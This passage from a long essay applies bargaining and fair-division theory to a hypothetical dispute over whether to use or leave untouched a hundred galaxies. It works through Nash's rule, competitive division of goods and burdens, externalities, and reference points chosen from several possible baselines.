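If a tenth of the population holds the non-use view and receives ten of the hundred galaxies, they leave those ten untouched and the expansionists use the other ninety. The non-use group still has a utility of −90, because its members care about how many galaxies are used, not who owns them. An expansionist group with ten galaxies would get 10 units of value from them and could be indifferent to the rest.

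Their share is worth something only if it prevents use. Owning ten galaxies improves the outcome by 10 on the non-use view if the expansionists would otherwise have used all hundred, but achieves nothing if they would have left those ten alone. Equal shares can therefore be worth very different amounts to two parties, even when their utilities have the same units.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. An untouched galaxy resembles one for people who object to resource use. If the galaxy is spared, all of them benefit, whether or not they helped to pay for it. So if a million people wanted to pay the expansionists to spare a galaxy, each would prefer that the other 999,999 paid.

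In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a private project 1,000 times as much as a shared good and cares almost nothing about other people's projects. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it, so everyone is a thousand times better off. The same reasoning applies to a shared bad. If each owner gained 1,000 from using their own galaxy but lost 1 for every galaxy in use, then using all the galaxies would make each owner gain 1,000 and lose 1,000,000, so they would all prefer a ban.

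But this requires everyone to dislike resource use at least a little. The expansionists in the running example don't mind it at all, so they would gain nothing from a ban. Forethought lists "nothingness" among shared goals that might be bad or worthless, but people with the non-use view would dispute that description.

### How a small change in weight tips a sum

Section two showed that when the weights on the two linear views change from 51–49 to 49–51, the outcome with the highest weighted sum jumps from using every galaxy to using none. If the expansionist view instead valued *x* galaxies at 10√*x*, its range would still be 100, but each extra galaxy would add less than the one before. With equal weights, the sum would then be highest at 25 galaxies. With weights of 51–49 it would be highest at about 27, and with 49–51 at about 23.

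Changing the scale moves the tipping point but doesn't remove it. MacAskill estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should weigh about four to ten times as much as goods. If we apply a ratio of four to the two linear views, so that a used galaxy counts four times as much against use as for it, the sum favours use only when the expansionist view has a weight above 80%. At a ratio of ten, the tipping point is about 91%, and just above it the sum still favours using every galaxy.

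Nash's rule avoids the jump, as section two showed, but changing the baseline can still move its result from one end of the range to the other.

### Using every galaxy with safeguards

When two parties disagree about whether resource use is good or bad, they have more room for a deal if the objection is to suffering rather than to resource use itself. The civilisation could use all hundred galaxies but choose algorithms that don't suffer, stop people from spreading wildlife and ban simulations of painful lives. Suppose these safeguards reduce the value of the outcome from 100 to 90 on the expansionist view. Some suffering remains, so the outcome is worth −10 to the party that objects to suffering, compared with −100 for unrestricted use.

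If an unaligned AI would otherwise use every galaxy for its own purposes, causing as much suffering as unrestricted human use would, *d* = (0, −100). With the safeguards, each side gains 90 and the product is 8,100. If 50 galaxies are used without safeguards, each side gains 50 and the product is 2,500. If the baseline is instead an untouched universe, *d* = (0, 0), and the suffering reducers would refuse even the safeguarded use, because −10 is a loss.

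| Baseline | Gains from 50 galaxies, no safeguards | Gains from 100 galaxies with safeguards | What Nash's rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses everything, *d* = (0, −100) | 50 and 50 | 90 and 90 | Safeguards everywhere |
| Each side controls half, *d* = (50, −50) | 0 and 0 | 40 and 40 | Safeguards everywhere |
| Untouched universe, *d* = (0, 0) | 50 and −50 | 90 and −10 | No use |
| Unrestricted use, *d* = (100, −100) | −50 and 50 | −10 and 90 | Full use, no safeguards |

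In the second row, the suffering reducers give the expansionists all 50 of their galaxies in return for safeguards on all 100. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares suffering in such trades to pollution. People who dislike a factory's smoke can pay the owner to install a filter, as the economist Ronald Coase suggested. Suffering reducers could similarly give up stars and planets to persuade others to use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. So a share of resources can still be useful to them for trade.

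With the new option, the weighted sum also no longer switches between unrestricted use and no use at equal weights. At 51 to 49, the safeguarded outcome has a total of 0.51 × 90 − 0.49 × 10 = 41, compared with 2 for unrestricted use. At 49 to 51, its total is 39, compared with 0 for no use. Safeguards have the highest sum at any expansionist weight between 10% and 90%, and Nash's rule also selects them when it starts from (0, −100). People who agree on the safeguards can therefore leave much of their disagreement about weights unresolved.

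None of this helps conservationists, who consider a galaxy used with safeguards as bad as any other used galaxy. They would gain nothing from the safeguards in the first row of the table, and their bargain with the expansionists would still leave 50 galaxies untouched.

The −10 figure also assumes that the safeguards work fairly well. Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, another essay on Reducing Suffering, argues that we can never lower the risk of terrible futures far enough. We could read −10 as a 10% chance that the safeguards fail completely and the suffering is as bad as without them. Starting from (0, −100), under Nash's rule, every galaxy is still used with safeguards if that chance is at most 50%. At 60%, about 17 of the 100 galaxies are left untouched. This objection doesn't rule out a deal from that baseline, but it may justify holding some galaxies back.

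Distance makes the safeguards more likely to fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a federation spanning the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, where messages from the farthest regions would take 55 million years to reach the centre. Distant settlers could destroy the inspectors, and nobody would know for a very long time. Instead, members of each faction could live in every galaxy and watch one another, or the factions could agree on what to send before the first probes leave. Values might still change over billions of years. An observer could probably tell from afar whether settlers had covered a galaxy's stars with machinery, but not whether the machinery suffered, so suffering reducers have another reason to ask for some untouched galaxies along with the safeguards.

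Moral objections can also be hard to overcome with money. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they are more willing to trade it for another sacred value. A conservationist might take an offer of extra wealth as an insult but consider a promise to protect every inhabited world.

### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

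*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, which Tomasik wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates such a deal with a dispute about wildlife. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering dramatically, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. The two groups are racing to build artificial general intelligence, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

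The animal welfarists could propose to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that, for the ecologists, this might be about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

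The gain depends on exactly what the ecologists want. In the example, they care more about the variety of species and about majestic animals than about the number of termites. But Tomasik quotes Ned Hettinger, who thinks that respecting nature includes respecting its painful killings. Ecologists who agreed with Hettinger might see no value in robots and simulations. If they valued every wild animal equally, the deal would be worth only 40 to them, and they would do better to race.

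Tomasik also works through a case with unequal odds. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and their utility under a deal is 100 − *w*²/100, where *w* is the animal welfarists' utility. Without a deal, the ecologists expect 80 and the animal welfarists 20. Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the animal welfarists about 34, so both gain even though the animal welfarists are much weaker.

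He recommends a similar approach to space. He thinks suffering reducers have very little chance of stopping settlement, so they should let others expand in return for more attention to future suffering. If they would stop settlement with probability *r*, the expansionists can expect a value of 100(1 − *r*) without a deal, and will accept safeguards everywhere only if these lower the value of settlement to them by at most 100*r*. The safeguards above lower it by 10, so the suffering reducers would need at least a 10% chance of stopping settlement to get them everywhere. With a 1% chance, only about 6 of the 100 galaxies would have safeguards under Nash's rule with equal weights.

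That calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the expansionists don't care about suffering at all. Tomasik points out that nearly everyone wants to prevent suffering to some extent. He therefore warns against hostile tactics, which could turn people against a concern they already share.

### Who needs permission

When bargaining starts from an untouched universe, the non-use side's veto may be unfair to expansionists. Nobody owns the hundred galaxies, and expansionists could argue that people don't need permission to use what nobody owns. John Locke thought people could make unowned land their own if they left enough, and as good, for others, and expansionists could meet this condition by leaving half the galaxies. But people with the non-use view object to the galaxies being used, so leaving them a share doesn't answer their objection.

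Someone who objects to suffering can also say that the dispute isn't about ownership. A farmer who owns a field may not torture animals in it, and the same should apply to someone who owns a galaxy. I find this convincing as an argument for compulsory safeguards, but it justifies banning all use only if no safeguards could ever be good enough.

Conservationists can't point to a victim when unfeeling machines cover a barren planet. An expansionist might compare them to the majority in section five who wanted to stop gay sex everywhere, and say that nobody should be able to veto harmless things that others do far away. A conservationist would reply that destroying something valuable is harmful even if nobody feels it. This reply is coherent, but it can't persuade anyone who sees no value in barren rock, and it would be hard to base a universal prohibition on it.

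Those who want to forbid resource use also have to justify what they take from others. A ban would deprive living expansionists of the future they most want. Expansionists may add that it would deny existence to enormous numbers of happy people. Benatar's view implies that these people lose nothing, because they never exist, but if he is wrong, their absence could be the largest loss in history. The argument about permission therefore depends partly on the disagreement about value that led the parties to bargain.

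One reason for restraint doesn't depend on that disagreement. Forethought expects the first periods of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. People can decide later to use a galaxy they have left alone, but they may never be able to reverse its settlement. This is a good reason to delay settlement while people think, though not to ban it for ever. Delay is risky for expansionists, since aliens might arrive first. Delay also helps only if people act on what they learn, and Tomasik expects future people would often do the wrong thing.

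Denying the non-use side a veto may give one to the expansionists. If everyone is free to use unowned galaxies, the baseline is (100, −100), and the expansionists can refuse any restriction that leaves them worse off. The safeguarded outcome leaves each side only 10 short of its best result, but either side would reject it if the baseline gave that side everything it wanted. That seems to me a strong reason not to treat either the freedom to use galaxies or the right to forbid their use as absolute.

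Majority voting would not solve the problem, because 51% of voters could decide what happens to every galaxy. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. Giving each side control of half the galaxies works better in this example, because both sides then gain 40 from safeguards. But if expansionists made up 99% of the population, they would object to the other 1% controlling half the galaxies. If each side instead controlled a share proportional to its population, the baseline would be (99, −99), and the expansionists would refuse to put safeguards everywhere at a cost of 10.

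## Dividing things that some want and others do not

Sign disputes also arise over ordinary possessions. An inheritance may include a house that one heir wants and another would hate to maintain, and a divorcing couple may have to decide who keeps a pet that only one of them wants. Economists have a theory of how to divide such mixtures, with its own zero point, but it assumes that each party cares only about the portion it receives. That assumption fits the people in section seven who object only to using their own share of resources, but not the non-use view, on which everyone's use is bad.

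### Budgets and prices

In a competitive division, every party has the same budget of play money and buys the portion it likes best. The prices must be set so that these purchases cover every item. An item that nobody wants has a negative price, so a party that takes it has more to spend on other things. Because the budgets are equal, each party could have bought any other party's portion, so nobody envies anyone else.

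Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale connected this market to bargaining in 1959. When everyone wants the items, competitive division maximises the product of the parties' utilities, so it is the Nash bargaining solution with each party getting nothing if they disagree. If the budgets are unequal, they serve as the bargaining weights. The result assumes that doubling a party's portion doubles its utility, which is true for expansionists with linear values but not for someone who would be content with one galaxy.

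*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to mixtures of wanted and unwanted items, where every item must go to someone. Each party's zero point is its utility before there is anything to divide. A party is "attracted" if some portion would give it positive utility, and "repulsed" if none would.

They prove that every such problem is positive, negative or null. In a positive problem, some division gives every attracted party more than zero and every repulsed party exactly zero. Competitive division then maximises the product of the attracted parties' utilities and leaves the repulsed parties at zero. In a negative problem, the burdens are so heavy that no division keeps every party at zero or above, and competitive division leaves everyone below zero. A null problem is the borderline case, where zero for everyone is on the Pareto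 frontier and competitive division gives everyone zero.

So the arrival of the items either makes no one worse off or makes everyone worse off. Under other rules, some parties can gain while others lose. *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which party 1 values two items at 4 and −2, and party 2 values them at 1 and −5. Competitive division gives the parties 1 and 0.25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from section two, with an equal split of both items as its baseline, gives them about 2.3 and −0.7, so party 2 would have preferred that the items never arrived.

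### From good news to bad news

The same researchers use an example with two parties and three items, *a*, *b* and *c*, to show how a problem changes type. Party 1 values the items at −1, −3 and *λ*, and party 2 values them at −2, −1 and *λ*. Items *a* and *b* are burdens, while *c* changes from a benefit to a burden as *λ* falls below zero.

| *λ* | Type of problem | Competitive results (party 1, party 2) |
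|---|---|---|
| 4 | Positive | (1, 1) |
| 3 | Positive | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | Null | (0, 0) |
| 1 | Negative | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 0 | Negative | (−0.75, −1.5), (−1, −1), (−2, −0.67) |
| −1 | Negative | (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1), (−2.5, −0.83) |
| −2 | Negative | (−2, −2), (−3, −1) |
| −3 | Negative | (−2.5, −2.5) |

At *λ* = 4, each party has a budget of 1. Item *c* costs 4, while *a* and *b* each have a price of −1. Party 1 takes *a*, which it minds less than *b*, and so has 2 to spend, enough for half of *c*. Its utility is −1 + 2 = 1. Party 2 does the same with *b*. At *λ* = 2, half of *c* exactly makes up for the burden of taking *a* or *b*, and at *λ* = 1 it is not enough.

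In a negative problem the budget is −1, so each party has to take on burdens that pay it a total of 1. At *λ* = −1, a price of 2/3 for each item works. Party 1 takes *a* and half of *c*, party 2 takes *b* and the other half, and both end up at −1.5. Prices of 1 for *a* and 0.5 each for *b* and *c* also work. Party 1 then takes only *a* and ends up at −1, while party 2 has to take both *b* and *c* to earn 1 and ends up at −2.

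### Why burdens are harder to divide

The shape of the frontier explains why there can be several results. When the parties share gains, the frontier bulges away from zero, while the curves along which the product of utilities is constant bend towards it, so the highest curve that reaches the frontier touches it at a single point. When the parties share losses, the frontier also bends towards zero, so curves of constant product can touch it in several places. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that these points of contact, called critical points, are the competitive results. Minimising the product of the losses wouldn't work, because the product is zero whenever one party bears no loss.

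A problem with two parties and *m* burdens can have up to 2*m* − 1 competitive results, and one example with six parties and five burdens has 31. The researchers suggest choosing the result with the largest product of losses, but give no specific moral argument for this choice. At *λ* = −1, that result is (−1.5, −1.5).

Their suggestion narrows the list to one result in almost every case, but that result can jump. As *λ* falls past about −0.73 in the example, the result moves from roughly (−2.37, −0.79) to (−1.37, −1.37), so making item *c* very slightly more unpleasant leaves party 1 one unit better off. With at least two burdens and four parties, any rule that always gives one efficient and envy-free result must sometimes produce such jumps in response to tiny changes in what the parties value.

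The guarantee that everyone benefits from an improvement also fails for burdens. Suppose party 1 values two chores at −1 and −4, and party 2 values them at −4 and −1. Each does the chore it minds less, and both end up at −1. Now suppose eight ninths of party 1's chore disappears. An equal split of all the remaining work would be worth −13/18 to party 2, so party 2 can fairly refuse to do all of its own chore. Party 1 then has to do at least 5/18 of that chore. That share alone is worth −10/9 to party 1, which leaves it worse off than before even though there is less work to do.

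Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that every efficient rule that gives a single result and leaves each party at least as well off as an equal split would has this problem in some cases. They point out that someone may then have a reason to sabotage improvements. Competitive division avoids the problem when all the items are goods and utilities are linear.

Negative problems are also harder to solve. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* that finding an exact competitive division of chores is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, which probably has no efficient general method, whereas efficient methods exist for goods. The difference may matter little for a bargain between a few value systems, because an exact division of chores can also be found efficiently when the number of parties is fixed.

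If each party cares only about its own portion, unwanted galaxies can't make a problem negative, because nobody has to take them, but unavoidable duties could. If parties with different value systems had to share the work of inspecting distant settlements, and that work outweighed what they gained from their galaxies, a small disagreement about how unpleasant the work was could change the division a great deal.

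### Giving a repulsed party nothing

Suppose whoever receives one of the hundred galaxies has to settle it. The expansionists value each galaxy they receive at 1, while the other party values each galaxy it receives at −1 and doesn't care about the rest. The other party is repulsed, so competitive division gives it nothing and gives the expansionists all 100 galaxies, for utilities of 0 and 100. The result would be the same if the other party had 99% of the weight or valued each galaxy at −1,000, because it already gets its favourite portion, which is no galaxies.

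More generally, how much a party dislikes something that others want makes no difference to a competitive division. Suppose 50 of the galaxies are barren and 50 contain life. Party 1 values every galaxy it receives at 1. Party 2 values each barren galaxy it receives at 1 and each living one at −*h*, because it would hate to run one. Party 1 takes the living galaxies, and the product of utilities is largest when party 2 gets all the barren ones. Each party ends up with 50 galaxies, whatever the value of *h*.

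If the baseline were an equal split, the division would depend on *h* again. Party 2's fallback would be 25 galaxies of each type, worth 25 − 25*h*. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, party 2 then receives 33 barren galaxies when *h* is 0, 25 when it is 1 and only 17 when it is 3. The more party 2 dislikes living galaxies, the worse its fallback and the fewer barren galaxies it receives. With an empty portion as the baseline, no party gets less because it dislikes something it never receives.

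Bogomolnaia and colleagues call this property independence of lost bids. It also removes one reason to lie, since a party can't gain by exaggerating its dislike of something it wasn't going to get. The exaggerated claims in section five helped whoever made them because Nash's rule depended on each party's view of a shared default.

A repulsed party may still feel that it got less than its fair share. Suppose three parties divide one item, which two of them value at 1 and the third at −1. Competitive division gives half to each of the first two. If each party instead owned a third of the item, the third party could give its share to party 1 in return for a favour, leaving party 1 with two thirds. The suffering reducers in section seven made a similar trade when they gave up galaxies in return for safeguards. In a competitive division, the third party has a budget but nothing to spend it on.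 That seems fair if the parties will never divide anything else, but if they have other business with each other, the third party loses a share it could have traded.

The theorem does not apply to the non-use view. An empty portion is an uncontroversial zero only because the theory assumes that no party cares what happens to the rest, and the non-use party does care. With no galaxies of its own, that party could have any utility from −100 to 0, depending on how many the expansionists use. Taking the untouched universe as zero instead would make the problem null and bring back the veto from section three.

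### Caring about other people's portions

Economists call the effect of one party's portion on another an externality. Some methods of fair division still work when externalities have a simple form. Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2021), in *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities*, consider parties who care whether they receive an item but not who gets it otherwise.

In one of their examples, party 1 values two items at 6 and 5, and loses 1 if it misses the first and 100 if it misses the second. Party 2 values them at 5 and 6, and loses 100 and 1. Giving each party its favourite seems fair if the losses are ignored, but it leaves each with a utility of 6 − 100 = −94, whereas swapping the items would give each 5 − 1 = 4.

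The solution is to subtract the value of not receiving an item from the value of receiving it. Party 1 then values the items at 7 and 105, and the usual methods for finding efficient and envy-free divisions work on the new numbers. The subtraction moves each party's zero to the outcome in which others get everything. Mishra and colleagues note that one can't define a Nash product for the original utilities, since those utilities may be positive or negative.

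On the non-use view, a galaxy is worth −1 whoever gets it. The value of receiving it minus the value of another party receiving it is therefore 0, so this party seems indifferent between all divisions. That is correct if every galaxy must be used, because every division then uses 100 galaxies. But this party cares only about how many galaxies are used, and a method that assumes full use leaves that out.

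The usual test for envy with externalities has the same limitation. It checks whether a party would gain by swapping its portion with someone else's. *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, by Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang, considers a stricter test, whether a party would gain if any two parties swapped. For a continuous resource and values that are never negative, they prove under mild assumptions that some division passes the stricter test. If the parties divide the whole resource, such a division gives each of the *n* parties at least 1/*n* of its best possible value.

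Their model does not cover negative values, but no swap changes how many galaxies are in use, so a party that wants galaxies left unused passes both tests even when all of them are used. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025), which extends market methods to burdens that everyone bears together, calls envy-freeness "vacuous" in that setting.

When the items can't be cut up, some envy may be unavoidable even without externalities. A common compromise is to require that any envy would disappear if the parties ignored one item. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) proves that externalities can make even this impossible. *n* parties can always remove envy by ignoring a number of items roughly proportional to √*n*, and some cases require that many.

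A stronger standard requires the envy to disappear no matter which relevant item the parties ignore. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is computationally hard to tell whether a division that meets this standard exists, even with three parties. These limits seem minor for a civilisation dividing billions of galaxies, because a few galaxies more or less would hardly matter. A much more serious problem is that envy does not reflect total use.

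### A guaranteed fraction of the range

*Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) treats each item as a separate decision, with one option for each party that could receive it. It also allows other kinds of options, so we can treat each galaxy as a choice between using it and leaving it alone. The non-use view can then gain from a galaxy being left alone.

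An older standard guarantees each of *n* parties at least 1/*n* of its best possible total, measured from zero. This can be impossible when values are negative. Suppose two parties divide three items, and each party loses 100 for every item that goes to the other. Each party's best total is 0, which it reaches by getting all three items, so each is entitled to at least 0. But one party will miss at least two items and lose at least 200. Even if it were given one of those items, its total would be no higher than −100.

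Aziz and colleagues instead measure from each party's worst total. A party's general fair share is

worst total + (best total − worst total)/*n*.

In the example this is −300 + 300/2 = −150. The party at −200 falls short, but changing one decision would bring it to −100, which is enough. There is a proof that taking turns always leaves each party at most one decision short. On its turn, a party picks the undecided item that matters most to it and chooses its preferred option.

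With one party on each side of the dispute about galaxies, the general fair shares are 50 for the expansionists and −50 for the non-use side. If they take turns, the civilisation uses 50 galaxies, as it does under Nash's rule from the anti-utopia point. With nine expansionist parties and one non-use party, each party decides whether to use ten galaxies, so the civilisation uses 90.

The guarantee has the same weakness as the anti-utopia point. Adding the cruel option from section two lowers the non-use side's fair share to −150, so using every galaxy without cruelty would more than satisfy the guarantee. Taking turns would still spare 50 galaxies as long as the expansionists preferred ordinary use to cruelty, so the procedure protects the non-use side better than the guarantee does.

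But taking turns can miss good compromises. If the other side's objection is to suffering, applying section seven's safeguards to every galaxy would be worth 90 to the expansionists and −10 to the other side. When each side chooses its favourite option on its own turns, the expansionists get 50 and the other side gets −50.

### Prices for whole outcomes

Parties can buy whole outcomes instead of portions. In *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2025), each party has a budget of play money and faces its own price for every outcome. In equilibrium, all parties choose the same lottery over outcomes, and no other lottery would raise more money at those prices. Parties may care about anything in an outcome, including other parties' portions. An equilibrium always exists and is efficient, though there may be several.

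In one example, three people choose between two new locations for their office. The first location gives them utilities of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 1. Staying put gives everyone 0. With equal budgets, the probability of the first location can be anywhere from one third to about 42%. Nash's rule gives 42% if we measure the third person's gains from 0. But this person gets at least 0.5 from either move, so one could argue that only the excess over 0.5 is a gain. Nash's rule then gives one third. Baselines between 0 and 0.5 give the probabilities in between. Here, uncertainty about one person's zero changes the probability by only about nine percentage points.

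Gul and Pesendorfer assume that no outcome is worse for anyone than disagreement. This rules out the untouched universe as the disagreement outcome for the two views about galaxies, because any use of them is worse on the non-use view. If disagreement instead leads to an AI using everything for its own purposes, the assumption holds, and equal budgets lead to an even chance of using all the galaxies or none, which is worth the same to both sides as using 50. Personal prices can therefore handle a party that objects to use by anyone, but only after someone has chosen a baseline that is bad enough for both sides.

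*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies choices that harm every party, such as where to put a landfill. Under a standard test, a decision is fair if no group could do better by taking its proportional share and acting alone. The test doesn't make sense for shared harms, because whatever the group chose would also harm people outside it. The paper proposes two replacements. Equilibria with personal prices and a positive cost for everyone pass both tests under a condition that the division of private burdens satisfies, but can be notably unfair without it. A different rule, which converts the harms into shared goods, passes one of the tests even without that condition.

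To treat the dispute about galaxies as a division of losses, we would measure each side's loss from its best outcome. The expansionists lose 100 − *x* and the non-use side loses *x*, and the product of these losses has its only critical point at 50 galaxies. With unequal weights, a larger exponent now means a larger share of the loss, so if the expansionists have 90% of the weight, their exponent must be 0.1 for the civilisation to use 90 galaxies. If we measure from the untouched universe instead, the expansionists have only gains. Dividing losses therefore also requires a baseline, and the one that leads to 50 galaxies combines two best outcomes that can't both happen.

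## Rules that avoid choosing a single baseline

Economists have looked for bargaining rules that don't require choosing a single disagreement point first. Some rules compute a reference point from the available outcomes or determine it together with the result. Others keep several possible disagreement points and assign each a probability.

### A reference point computed from the options

In *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems*, Conley, McLean and Wilkie (1996) start with a set of possible utilities and no disagreement point. They restate the conditions behind Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Kalai's proportional rule (which gives the parties gains in a fixed ratio) for this setting, and prove an impossibility result in each case.

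The galaxies example shows how Nash's conditions conflict. If we write the non-use view as 100 − *x*, the two views have mirror-image options, so equal treatment requires using 50 galaxies. If we then remove every option that uses fewer than 40, the rule should still select 50 by the independence condition from section two, because it had not selected any of the removed options. But each view now has a range of 60, and subtracting 40 from the expansionist utilities makes the options mirror images again, so equal treatment requires 70, the midpoint of the remaining options. Specifying a disagreement point prevents this conflict, because subtracting 40 from one party's utilities also lowers its fallback by 40, and the two positions are no longer alike.

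The remedy is a reference function, a formula that picks, for each set of outcomes, a point from which to measure gains. Conley and colleagues apply conditions that compare different sets only when those sets have the same reference point. If the formula takes each party's worst available utility, the reference point is (0, 0) for the full range and (40, 0) for the shortened one. The independence condition therefore no longer applies to the pair, and the rule can select 50 in one case and 70 in the other. With this restriction, Conley and colleagues can characterise close analogues of the familiar bargaining rules.

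This reference point is the anti-utopia point from section four. It may not be achievable, but that isn't a technical obstacle. *Extending the Nash Solution to Choice Problems with Reference Points* (Sudhölter and Zarzuelo, 2012) derives Nash's rule from a set of conditions even when the reference point lies outside the set of possible outcomes.

The difficulty is that there are many formulas, and they give different results. In section four's galaxies example with the cruel option added, the anti-utopia point led to 100 galaxies and the random dictator point led to 50. A third formula uses the centre of gravity of all the possible utilities. With the non-use view again written as −*x*, this point is (33.3, −133.3), which leads to about 83 galaxies. Each formula treats the parties alike and adjusts correctly when someone changes a zero or a unit.

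The method in *Axiomatizations of the Euclidean compromise solution* (2011) selects the available outcome nearest to the utopia point, where every party gets its best utility at once. Without the cruel option, the utopia point for the galaxies is (100, 0), and the nearest outcome uses 50 galaxies. But distances depend on the units of utility. If we double the non-use view's numbers, the nearest outcome uses only 20 galaxies, so we must also choose how to normalise the utilities.

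Computing the reference point removes one source of disagreement, because nobody has to predict what would happen if talks failed. The parties must instead agree on a formula and on which outcomes count as available. Each side can work out in advance which formula favours it.

### Choosing the result and the reference together

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, tries to derive the reference point from the same principles as the result. In his example, two roommates share the only available apartment in town and must agree on rules for cleaning, cooking and inviting friends. If they don't agree, they still have to live together, and they will settle into some pattern that neither can improve on alone, but nobody can say in advance which one.

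Vartiainen's rule therefore selects a pair of outcomes, a result *s* and a reference outcome *r*. He adapts Nash's four conditions to such pairs:

- The result must be on the Pareto frontier.
- Changing a party's zero or unit must change its numbers in the pair and nothing else.
- If the parties' possible utilities are symmetric, at least one selected pair must treat them equally.
- If some options disappear but a selected pair is still available, the rule must go on selecting the surviving pairs and no others.

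He proves that only one rule meets all four. It selects the pair that maximises

(*s1* − *r1*)(*s2* − *r2*),

where the result is at least as good as the reference for both parties. Given *r*, the result is the ordinary Nash solution. Given *s*, the reference is the outcome from which the product of the gains is as large as possible.

This rule does not apply to the original example of a hundred galaxies, because Vartiainen assumes that at least one outcome is better for both parties than some other outcome, and no number of galaxies is better for both parties than another. Adding the default AI-shaped future from section five satisfies this assumption. If an AI might use everything for its own purposes, the rule selects that future, (0, −100), as the reference and 50 galaxies as the result.

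The rule selects a reference that makes the gains large, so it tends to select terrible outcomes. When the cruel option is available, the rule measures gains from (0, −300) and uses all 100 galaxies. The independence condition does not prevent this, because removing the cruel option would remove half of the selected pair.

Suppose we add a second catastrophe that mirrors the first, worth −200 to the expansionists and −100 on the non-use view. The reference can then be a lottery between the two catastrophes, and every number of galaxies from 0 to 100 ties for first place. The rule uses every galaxy if the first catastrophe becomes one unit worse on the non-use view, but none if the second instead becomes one unit worse for the expansionists. Vartiainen acknowledges that the rule isn't continuous. This seems a serious flaw for a decision about the cosmos, because nobody could estimate the badness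 of two imaginary catastrophes to within the value of one galaxy.

The result also depends on all four conditions, and Vartiainen shows that dropping any one of them makes other rules possible. Without the independence condition, we could draw a line from the point that combines the parties' worst utilities to the point that combines their best, then take the highest available outcome on it as the result and the lowest as the reference. With the first catastrophe alone, this version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses 75 galaxies instead of 100.

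Vartiainen complains that writers on arbitration typically don't explain why their chosen disagreement point would come about if talks fail. His theorem doesn't show that his own reference outcome would come about either. Roommates who can't agree on the cleaning may settle into habits unlike the reference outcome, and one who expects to do better under those habits has no reason to accept a deal measured from the reference outcome.

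### Agreeing before the fallback is known

Another approach keeps the forecast but treats it as uncertain. Suppose a coin toss will decide what happens if talks fail. The parties can wait for the toss and bargain from the baseline it produces. Or they can agree now, measuring each party's gains from its average utility over the two baselines.

Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*, show that Nash's rule follows from a condition about agreements made before the baseline is known. If a fair coin toss will decide between two baselines, one leading to result A and the other to result B, an agreement made before the toss must lead to the point halfway between A and B. They require this only where the halfway point is on the frontier and the frontier has no corner at A or B. This condition replaces Nash's independence condition, which many people find the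 least convincing of his four. According to Vartiainen, Chun and Thomson also need continuity, and they assume that outcomes worse than the baseline for some party have no effect on the result.

De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, proves that for two parties, Nash's rule is the only one that meets the following two conditions. First, the result must stay the same if the baseline moves part of the way towards it. When two parties split one unit from a baseline of (0.4, 0), Nash's rule gives them 0.7 and 0.3. If they have a 50% chance of getting this division even when talks break down, the baseline becomes (0.55, 0.15), and the rule still gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Second, each party must get at least its average from a lottery in which one party, chosen at random, takes as much as it can without pushing anyone below the baseline. From the original baseline,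 the first party would get 1 or 0.4, which averages 0.7. For larger groups, the proof also assumes a smooth frontier.

These conditions don't make Nash's rule the only reasonable choice under uncertainty. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun 2021) describes a family of rules that respond linearly to the baseline. The family includes the egalitarian rule from section two, which equalises gains but needs comparable units. The case for Nash's rule therefore still depends partly on the units not being comparable.

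### Averaging three baselines

Suppose the two views about galaxies give equal probability to three baselines: an untouched universe, (0, 0), an AI that uses everything for itself, (0, −100), and a present plan to use 80 galaxies, (80, −80). Averaging the baselines first gives

*d* = (80/3, −180/3) = (26.7, −60),

and Nash's rule with equal weights uses (26.7 + 60)/2 = 43.3 galaxies. If the parties instead find the result for each baseline separately, they get 0, 50 and 80, which also average 43.3.

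The two methods match because the frontier is straight. On a straight frontier, the number of galaxies is half the difference between the two disagreement utilities, and the average of these differences equals the difference between the averages. So neither side gains or loses on average by waiting to learn which baseline applies.

Even on a straight line, averaging the baselines and averaging the results can give different answers if a result reaches the end of the line. The baseline (0, −300) would lead to 150 galaxies, but there are only 100, so the rule stops there. If (0, 0) and (0, −300) are equally probable, averaging the baselines gives 75 galaxies, while averaging the results gives 50.

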